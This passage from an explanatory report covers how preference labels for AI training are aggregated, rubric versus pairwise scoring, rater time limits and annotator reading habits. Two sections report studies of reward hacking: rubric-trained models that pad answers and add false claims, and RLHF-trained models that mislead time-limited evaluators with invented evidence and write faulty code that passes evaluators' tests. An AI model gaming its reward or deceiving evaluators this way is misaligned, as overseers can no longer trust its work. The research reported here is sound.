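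Adding a third criterion can make the result more extreme. Suppose a reply must also be clear, and each of the three annotators fails it on a different criterion. The reply then passes every criterion by two votes to one, although all three annotators would reject it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with this structure, in which employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device.

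Voting on each criterion first can therefore make the outcome more lenient, while the study of dress codes and school meals found that splitting the question made it harsher. The results differ because the steps come in a different order. Balagopalan and colleagues applied the rule to each worker's answers separately, so a worker who reported even one feature was recorded as finding a violation. If they had first taken a majority vote on each feature, any feature that only a few workers noticed would have been dropped before they applied the rule. A dataset's documentation needs to state the order as well as the rule, because "any violation counts" describes both procedures.

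How often the paradox occurs depends on how common each combination of answers is. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated its probability for two yes-or-no questions. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, three people produce the paradox 9.4% of the time. If nearly everyone gives one of the three combinations in the table, and those three are equally common, they produce it 21.6% of the time.

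Adding annotators can make the paradox more common. In the case that gave 21.6%, a panel of 11 produces it 62% of the time. About two-thirds of people consider the reply accurate and two-thirds consider it safe, but only one-third consider it both, and a larger panel reflects those proportions more reliably. These figures are calculated rather than measured in real annotation, and they assume that people answer independently of one another. The paradox should be rarer when the people who find a reply accurate are mostly the same ones who find it safe.

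### What a recombination rule has to give up

A better voting rule can't remove the problem altogether. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet three conditions and always produce a complete and logically consistent set of group answers. The rule must work for any combination of consistent individual answers, treat all annotators equally, and base the group's answer to each question only on the individual answers to that question, in the same way for every question. Majority voting on every question meets these conditions, which is why it can result in a reply being labelled accurate, safe and unacceptable.

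In practice, developers relax one of the requirements. They can select annotators who tend to agree, as the Llama 2 team did with its entry tests, so that troublesome combinations of answers become rarer. They can let a senior reviewer decide, which treats annotators unequally. They can count votes on accuracy and safety only and derive the overall verdict from those votes, which ignores what annotators think of the reply as a whole.

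Another option is to leave some questions undecided. List and Pettit show that a group's answers to three linked questions, like those in the table, can't contradict each other if each answer needs the support of more than two-thirds of the group. In a panel of three, that means all three people. The annotators in the table don't all agree on any question, so the developer would learn only that the reply is disputed. That may still be better than recording a confident label.

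Where questions have correct answers, it is possible to work out which method finds them more often. Suppose each of three annotators has a 70% chance of being right about accuracy and, independently, a 70% chance of being right about safety. The two methods then accept replies with these probabilities:

| Reply | Vote on each question, then apply the rule | Apply the rule to each annotator, then vote |
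|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe | 61% | 49% |
| Accurate but unsafe | 17% | 11% |

Voting on each question accepts more good replies than voting on the overall verdict, but also more bad ones. List shows that this pattern is general. Voting on each question is at least as likely to give the right result when the reply is acceptable, and voting on the overall verdict is at least as likely to do so when it isn't. So a developer who mainly fears unsafe financial advice has a reason to ask for overall verdicts, and one who is losing too many good replies has a reason to count votes on each question.

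Adding annotators wouldn't fix the overall vote in this example. Each annotator accepts a good reply only when they are right about both accuracy and safety, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so a very large panel voting on the whole reply would almost always reject it. If the same panel voted on each question separately, it would almost always accept the reply, because about 70% of annotators would be right on each one.

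If the question is a matter of taste, it has no correct answer. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better, and Lisa wants the rib restaurant for the same reason. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is closer. A majority thinks food quality should decide, and a majority thinks the rib restaurant has better food, yet two of the three want the bistro.

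Kornhauser and Sager think that the friends should obviously go to the bistro. People have the final say over their own preferences, so the group has no reason to examine why they hold them. A judgement, such as whether somebody broke a contract, has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on the person making it. On this view, a developer who wants to know which poem people like should ask them that, rather than reconstruct the answer from separate votes on rhythm and imagery. Whether a reply is accurate is much closer to the contract case. Many comparisons of chatbot replies mix preference and judgement, since an annotator may express a taste for short answers and judge the facts in the same click.

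In 1993, Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges who face the paradox should discuss which method suits the case and hold a "metavote" on it, rather than use the same method every time. The choice depends partly on whether the outcome matters more than the reasons and how serious the consequences are. Annotators who work alone can't discuss or vote on the method, so the developer has to choose it, preferably before seeing which one gives more convenient labels.

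### When different people answer each part

A developer who has the complete table can at least see that only one annotator accepts the reply. If one group of people judges accuracy and another judges safety, the developer cannot see this, because the dataset shows only that two-thirds found the reply accurate and two-thirds found it safe. The totals would be the same if two-thirds of people found the reply both accurate and safe and the rest found it neither, in which case a majority would accept it instead of a minority.

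The totals do set some limits. If a share a of people find the reply accurate and a share s find it safe, the share who find it both must lie in this range:

max(0, a + s − 1) ≤ share who find it both ≤ min(a, s)

If 70% find the reply accurate and 70% find it safe, between 40% and 70% would accept it, so the developer can't tell whether a majority would. Hiring more people for each group would make both 70% figures more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range. If there are five criteria and 90% of people consider each one satisfied, the range is 50% to 90%. Asking even a modest number of people all the questions would help, because it would show how often the same person objects for more than one reason.

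Splitting the work also means that nobody has to weigh one quality against another. For example, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used in their tests of hidden context, covers helpfulness and harm in separate tasks. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, crowd workers considered quality, completeness and factual accuracy when choosing the more helpful response. In the harm task, they considered only harm and had no definition of it. Neither task measured how much helpfulness a person would give up for a safer response. A reward model trained on both sets will still contain some trade-off between the two qualities, but that trade-off may depend largely on how many comparisons of each type the developer included.

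Annotators agree more when they answer separate questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement between crowd workers was 69.0% when they judged helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. This helps developers who need consistent labels. But some of the disagreement about the overall preference presumably came from people who saw the same strengths and faults and weighed them differently. Separate questions leave that disagreement out of the data without resolving it. In *Safe RLHF*, the developers set the balance between helpfulness and safety themselves during training. This makes the trade-off adjustable, but the balance then reflects the developers' preferences rather than the annotators'.

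Annotation projects can also ask the narrow questions and keep the overall one. For *SafeSora* (2024), a dataset for text-to-video models, annotators compared two videos on four aspects of helpfulness and then said which was more helpful overall. Developers can use such data to check whether a formula, such as a weighted sum of criteria, reproduces annotators' overall choices.

However, the preceding questions may change people's overall answers. The *SafeSora* team added those questions to direct annotators' attention, and someone who has just compared two videos on four listed aspects may give less weight to anything that wasn't on the list. To measure that effect, a developer could ask a random group of annotators only the overall question and compare their choices with everyone else's.

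## Scoring by rubric instead of overall preference

A rubric splits the evaluation of a reply into separate criteria and can set in advance how much each one counts. An annotator or an AI grader marks each criterion, and a formula turns the marks into a score, so nobody has to judge which reply is better overall.

### From criteria to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Doses are in milliequivalents (mEq).

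| Criterion | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the problem at first | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, which gives 780 mEq | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | Important | 3 |
| Interprets one of the test results | Optional | 2 |
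| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | −1 |

A language model wrote these criteria and points from a reference answer. In other projects, doctors or lawyers write them. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with one weight per category, which they chose by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively, so that a reply earns the weight by avoiding the fault. The score is:

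r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. In reinforcement learning, this score can replace the reward model's score.

Because the formula is a sum, points on some criteria can make up for failure on others. Suppose a reply recommends all 780 mEq, and a grader fails it on the dose and the explanation of partial correction but passes it on everything else. It loses 1.7 of the 5.3 available points and scores 0.68, although it recommends five times the right dose. A rule that required a pass on every criterion would reject it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines an acceptable response as one that meets every requirement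 on its checklist, but its training method uses a weighted average, which is less strict.

### How weights decide the winner

A developer could write a three-item rubric for the question about credit-card debt and a new car:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A (car loan) | Reply B (pay the debt first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the existing debt will cost | 5 | No | Yes |
| Describes ways to get a car | 4 | Yes | No |
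| Sets out a monthly budget | 2 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 6/11 = 0.55 | 5/11 = 0.45 |

Reply A wins when the first weight is 5. If the developer raises that weight to 7 and the annotators' answers stay the same, A scores 6/13, or 0.46, and B scores 7/13, or 0.54, so B wins.

Suppose reply A quotes an interest rate that no lender offers. Accuracy isn't on the rubric, so A gets the same score whether the rate is real or invented. In an overall comparison, an annotator who noticed the false rate could take it into account.

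The choice of criteria may matter more than their exact weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model with different versions of their rubrics and tested it on 1,000 medical prompts. The model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% when they removed the labels showing each criterion's importance, but 34.9% when they kept just the essential criteria. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, possibly because these were written by a model and didn't cover the mistakes that mattered.

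The team also tried having the grader read the rubric and then give a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up points with fixed weights. The grader uses the rubric as a reminder of what to look for and decides how much each item counts.

### Lawyers with points and lawyers with pairs

It is hard to test whether rubrics or overall preferences measure quality better, because each method defines quality in its own way. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by deliberately producing work of different quality.

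They took 30 tasks from a collection of realistic commercial legal work, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. For each task, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write an "excellent", a "good" and an "intermediate" answer, with the level applying to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad attempt.

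The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with a rubric that legal experts had written or compared them in pairs, with no option for a tie. The lawyers alternated between methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

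| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation measures how closely a ranking of the three levels, based on all the judgements on a task, matches the intended ranking. It ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal. The win rate is the share of individual judgements that favoured the answer from the higher level, with 50% expected by chance.

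The gap looks larger in the rank correlations than in the win rates because pooling magnifies a modest advantage. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. For a developer who plans to collect only one judgement per pair, the win rates are the better guide, and there comparisons led by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

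Individual rubric criteria often didn't distinguish between answers from different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from two levels on a single criterion that awarded points, both received the same number about three-quarters of the time. When the comparison was between an excellent and an intermediate answer, the excellent one received more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Leaving out penalties barely improved the lawyers' rankings.

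Penalties mattered much more when GPT-5.4 did the scoring. It gave intermediate answers 9.4 points on average and excellent ones 10.3, but it deducted 1.9 points from the intermediate answers and 3.0 from the excellent ones, so the excellent answers had slightly lower totals. All eight AI models tested recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by scoring them.

### How much of the advantage was length

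The answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, which means they weren't judging by length alone, but length could still have influenced them.

To find out how much, the team had Claude rewrite the weaker answers so that they were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the new answers in place of the old. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, and now preferred it only 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues interpret the change with a simple model:

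win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The model predicts that the excellent answer would have won 57% of the time if the answers had been equally long. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

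An association with length isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal answer may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. Rewriting an answer can also change more than its length. The 57% can't be compared directly with the rubrics' 54.2%, because the team reversed the lengths only for comparisons. Rubrics that reward completeness might also have done worse with the lengths reversed.

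The intended order may not match the answers' actual quality, since "excellent" describes the instruction that Claude received. When GPT-5.4 checked the levels, it preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs. The team had kept the differences subtle so that comparing the answers wouldn't be too easy. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order less often than the others, in 55.7% of their comparisons and 50.6% of their rubric judgements. They may have judged less carefully or had a different idea of excellent work.

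All six qualities also rose and fell together in these answers, but they can vary separately in real legal work. For example, a brief can be thorough but unclear. The team tested answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others only with GPT-5.4, and comparisons still led by a similar margin.

Finally, the experiment tested only the rubrics supplied with the tasks, which had between 2 and 26 criteria. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items related to the six qualities, but most of those were about completeness. Rubrics with more items about judgement or nuance might have done better. The results are good evidence that these rubrics missed much of what the lawyers noticed in comparisons, but weaker evidence about rubrics in general. Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics where developers need to know why one answer is better.

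### Whose standard the annotator applies

With a rubric, annotators apply someone else's standard, while a question about preference may let them apply their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls instructions prescriptive if annotators must all apply one stated view, and descriptive if they are invited to give their own. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive instructions, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

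The team had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

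Asking annotators about specific criteria instead of their overall preference didn't raise agreement by itself. Agreement rose only when they had detailed guidelines. Annotators given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views.

An agreement score means different things depending on whether annotators are applying detailed guidelines or giving their personal views. If they disagree about how to apply guidelines, either someone has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can try to fix the problem. If they agree, they have understood the guidelines in the same way, though they might all think the guidelines are wrong. When annotators give their personal views, their disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure, but it may also come from carelessness, and the researcher can't tell the two apart from the score.

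Many preference datasets fall somewhere in between. Llama 2's annotators, for example, gave their own preferences but followed written criteria. Röttger and colleagues warn that data collected without a clear choice between the two aims neither captures the range of opinion nor reflects one view consistently.

Rubrics vary in how much they leave to the grader's judgment. "Recommends about 150 mEq" leaves little choice, while "has an appropriate tone" leaves almost as much room for taste as an overall preference. Knowing what a "yes" will lead to can change people's answers even on factual criteria, as the study of dress codes and school meals found.

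High agreement between AI graders also calls for caution. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that it often comes from shared reliance on surface features such as formatting. According to the abstract, as quoted by OpenTrain, sharing only the structure of a rubric restored 62% of the graders' total agreement. If so, much of the consistency a rubric produces may come from its structure, whether or not its criteria are good.

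### What developers gain from rubrics

Scoring by rubric records which criteria each reply met, so a developer can see why a reply scored badly and check whether the grader was right. If a criterion turns out to be a mistake, the developer can remove it and recalculate the scores without asking anyone to judge the replies again. Developers can't do any of this with a stored comparison, because it records only which reply the annotator preferred.

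HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses this approach. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations, and clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for them. Its results showed that good average scores could hide much worse performance in the worst cases, particularly in emergencies and when a model needed to ask for missing context.

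Doctors can't mark thousands of answers every time a model changes, so an AI model does the scoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, adds tasks from clinical work, and in about a third of its examples doctors were trying to make models fail. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) found that a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians outscored human specialists who had unlimited time and web access. But a higher rubric score doesn't establish that doctors would prefer the model's answers overall.

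Rubrics can also work well as training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters and tested the results on HealthBench:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI grader's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
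| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the human-written ones, provided the model writing them could see a good answer. However, in all three rubric conditions the grader read the rubric and then gave one overall score, so these gains didn't come from adding up points. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, where this isn't a concern, the best rubric method still beat the plain overall rating, but by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

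Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with an AI model's ratings of one answer at a time, not with human choices between two answers, so their results don't contradict *JudgmentBench*.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes a closer comparison with preference-based training. The researchers had a language model write checklists for 130,000 instructions and give each item a weight from 0 to 100. For each item, they averaged 25 scores from an AI grader. If code could check the requirement, such as how often a letter appears, they also included a program's result in the average.

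The checklists improved a small model on all five tests. Its score on one test of following detailed instructions rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Using a leading reward model instead raised that score to 82.0% but made the small model worse on two other instruction-following tests. The reward model did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, so the paper's title is a little too strong. As one would expect, checklists did best where the task was to satisfy a list of requirements.

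The most useful evidence comes from people who judged the finished work as a whole. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then trained another model to write research plans, rewarding it for the share of rubric items each plan satisfied. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the rubric items and, overall, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

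Developers can combine different kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which combining rubric rewards with automatic checks for correct answers worked better than using either alone.

### When a model learns to satisfy the list

Flaws in a rubric matter far more in training than in ordinary grading, because a model can learn to earn points without writing better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes: the grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important.

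To examine bad grading, one study trained a small model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Three stronger models then checked the grader's decisions. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The grader's most common mistake was to credit a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better grader, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

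Better grading did not make rubric judgments agree with overall preferences. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 2.91 lower on conciseness and 1.02 lower on overall quality.

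This closely resembles the invented interest rate in the car-loan example, except that accuracy had a low weight instead of none. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can ramble or mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy a criterion about medical safety by adding a stock line about consulting a doctor.

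The evidence of declining quality comes from AI judges, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people which answers they preferred. They also trained each version only once, and their analysis doesn't prove that the distribution of weights caused the decline. But the results weaken the case for using HealthBench to measure progress in rubric training, because the same pattern appeared on HealthBench. Its criteria also mostly reward an answer for including things.

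The findings on length seem to conflict with *JudgmentBench*, where overall preferences tended to favour longer answers. This may be because the answers were long for different reasons. The longer answers in *JudgmentBench* came from instructions to do better work, while Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model added false claims as its answers grew longer. People judging overall quality can favour longer answers in the first case and mark them down in the second, but a rubric that lists things to include will tend to give them higher scores in both.

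Several teams have added safeguards against padding. Goel and colleagues found that plans grew much longer during training, so they imposed a strict length limit on the final plan. In early work on checklists, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and without excess information, and gave it the maximum weight.

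Other methods make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed list. Hiding 30% to 50% worked best. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends checking criteria with programs where possible and showing AI graders only the information they need. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test such defences by planting known biases in a grader and observing when the model begins to exploit them.

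### Working backwards from preferences to criteria

Developers can collect overall preferences first and then look for criteria that explain them, instead of asking experts to list everything that matters. Yang and colleagues cite several recent projects that do this, including one that derives new criteria from pairwise comparisons during training. These new criteria can cover faults that nobody expected when training began.

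Preferences can also reveal problems with existing rubrics. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that rubrics often miss subtle criteria and include redundant ones, which reduces their agreement with human preferences. Redundant criteria give some qualities more weight than intended. If the debt rubric had two items worth 5 points each, "explains what the debt will cost" and "mentions interest charges", almost any reply that met one would meet the other. The cost of the debt would then count for about 10 points instead of 5, enough to put reply B ahead. Shen and colleagues' method splits broad criteria into finer ones and removes those that overlap or favor worse replies.

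In September 2026, Meta researchers tried a related approach to academic writing, using published sections written by experts as examples of what a grader should prefer. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that AI judges without a rubric preferred AI-written replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric, the judge scored the AI-written section higher every time. The researchers then built rubrics that favoured the expert writing, and a model trained with them improved substantially. The human evidence consisted of 38 judgements, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers, though one of the researchers announced that the problem of "AI slop" was solved.

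Criteria derived from preferences will also reproduce whatever influenced those preferences. A program that analysed the lawyers' original comparisons might well produce the criterion that good legal work covers more points, because the better answers were almost always longer. To find out whether the lawyers valued coverage or just liked longer answers, a developer would need comparisons between answers of similar length, and that dataset has very few.

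## Time limits and judgements formed on the spot

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, and length still seems to have influenced them. Many people who rate chatbots for a living also have to meet a time target set by someone else.

### How long raters get

The data-labelling industry calls the expected time for a task its average handling time. According to *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, published by the German political foundation FES, the AI company and its supplier agree on this figure for each type of task. An annotator who gets an unusually long or difficult item has to finish it in the time set for a typical one.

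The best-documented examples come from people who rate Google's AI products. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that contractors had as little as three minutes to check answers by Bard, then Google's chatbot, on subjects in which they had no specific expertise, from medication doses to state laws. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the limit for some Google raters had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and WIRED reported limits of five minutes.

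Workers gave similar accounts in a survey of 160 data workers in the United States that CWA, an American trade union, helped run. Of these workers, 69% had time targets, and more than half of that group said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One rater described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. The percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, because the union is organising these workers and nobody has a full list of them to sample from.

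More than 60% also said that they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the target time was too short. If people mostly skip the longest and hardest items, the dataset may contain too few of the comparisons that most need careful judgement.

Suppose a task shows two answers of 500 words each. At 250 words a minute, an annotator needs four minutes just to read them. A three-minute limit is too short for that, a five-minute limit leaves one minute to compare and check the answers, and a 15-minute limit leaves 11. If each answer makes five claims worth looking up, and each search takes a minute, a conscientious annotator would just about finish in 15 minutes. Many tasks are shorter, and three minutes may be enough to check a single figure, such as the number of pandas in zoos.

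More time wouldn't necessarily lead to more checking, because the instructions can also limit how much raters check. The guidelines that Alba saw asked raters to look for inaccurate and misleading information using only their existing knowledge or a quick web search. For helpfulness ratings, they stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, and the guidelines called the mistake minor.

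Google told Alba that some raters may have been judging tone or presentation instead of accuracy, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed workers' claims that an automated system flagged them for taking too long.

### What people notice without checking

An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is long, fluent and confident in tone, but checking whether it is true usually takes a search. Annotators in a hurry are therefore likely to give less weight to accuracy and more to length, fluency and tone. There is good evidence that people rely on these last three features even without a time limit.

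In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts for ten types of error, while other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Most of the texts were written by models that are now obsolete. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the prompt did.

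In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to use different tones. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors the crowd workers had missed.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
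| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each tone, so the rise they found, from 12.5% to 24.6%, could be chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. But for confident answers, the gap between the crowd workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to dismiss, even though the researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

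Paying by the task gives people a reason to rush even without a deadline, so the workers may have been in a hurry anyway. They earned £0.30 for rating the quality of a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical quality rating took less than about 83 seconds and a typical error check less than about 2 minutes 46 seconds. The error check included seven or more questions about each answer, and workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

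First impressions probably mattered as well. Some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, as an attention check. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall opinion and then answer the specific questions in line with it. Asking about accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that workers judge it independently.

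Checking an answer for errors just before rating it also made workers' overall quality ratings more closely related to almost every type of error, compared with the ratings of people who judged quality alone. *SafeSora*'s preliminary questions could have the same effect. This might help a developer who worries that annotators are rushing, since a question about facts could remind them to consider the facts.

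Quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. They also correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a third group of workers found the answers. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't prove that a confident tone raises the rating.

### Learning to pass a three-minute check

If people approve answers that look right, a model trained on their approval may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, one a version of Llama 2.

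The first model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question to decide which option was correct. The second model wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and they could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

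| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' decisions that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Passages, human judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up 18.3 percentage points |

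Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved them 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by giving the programming model full marks for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Given this reward, it isn't surprising that the model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its code also became harder to read.

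The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the three minutes allowed, an evaluator could read about a fifth of a passage, and the model's argument may well have influenced which part they read.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much harm the time limit did, because the same limit applied before and after training. The passage model became better at fooling people who had limited time, even though the feedback used to train it wasn't rushed. Some of that feedback came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who work at their own pace. The other reward was based on judgements of arguments by people who were told to do their best without any time constraint.

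Evaluators would probably have made fewer mistakes with more time. The correct answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But those people weren't reading a model's argument for the wrong answer, so their success doesn't show that extra time would be enough. To test this, Wen and colleagues would have needed a third group that read the same misleading arguments without a deadline.

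### What annotators actually read

A stored choice doesn't show whether the annotator finished reading either response. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded this by blurring the text until annotators moved the mouse over it. Each of the 300 participants compared ten pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

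The responses averaged only about 136 words and participants could re-read anything they liked, but they often decided before reaching the end. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, particularly in the one they rejected (an average of 21.7 words, against 15.6 in the one they chose).

Stopping early can be sensible, since an annotator may need only two sentences to see that a response is useless. But annotators who stop early can misjudge a response whose most important part comes last. Suppose a reply to the debt question starts by recommending a car loan and ends with a warning not to take one until the credit card is paid off. An annotator who stops halfway will judge the recommendation without the warning, but the user would receive both. Stopping early may also favour padded responses, because an annotator can see that a response is long without reading the padding.

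Participants re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74.0% looked at their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check of the preferred answer. If so, people checked that their choice was good more often than they checked that the alternative was bad, which might make them less likely to notice that they had rejected the better response.

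Participants who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315), and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. Slow reading in this experiment seems to have been mainly a sign of a difficult choice rather than of better judgement. Re-reading, however, was more common among participants who agreed.

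These results don't prove that re-reading makes people agree, because participants were not randomly assigned to re-read. Moving a mouse over blurred text is also slower than ordinary reading, as several people in a pilot complained. Annotators with a normal screen might read more of each response, or skim it faster.

### When a deadline helps

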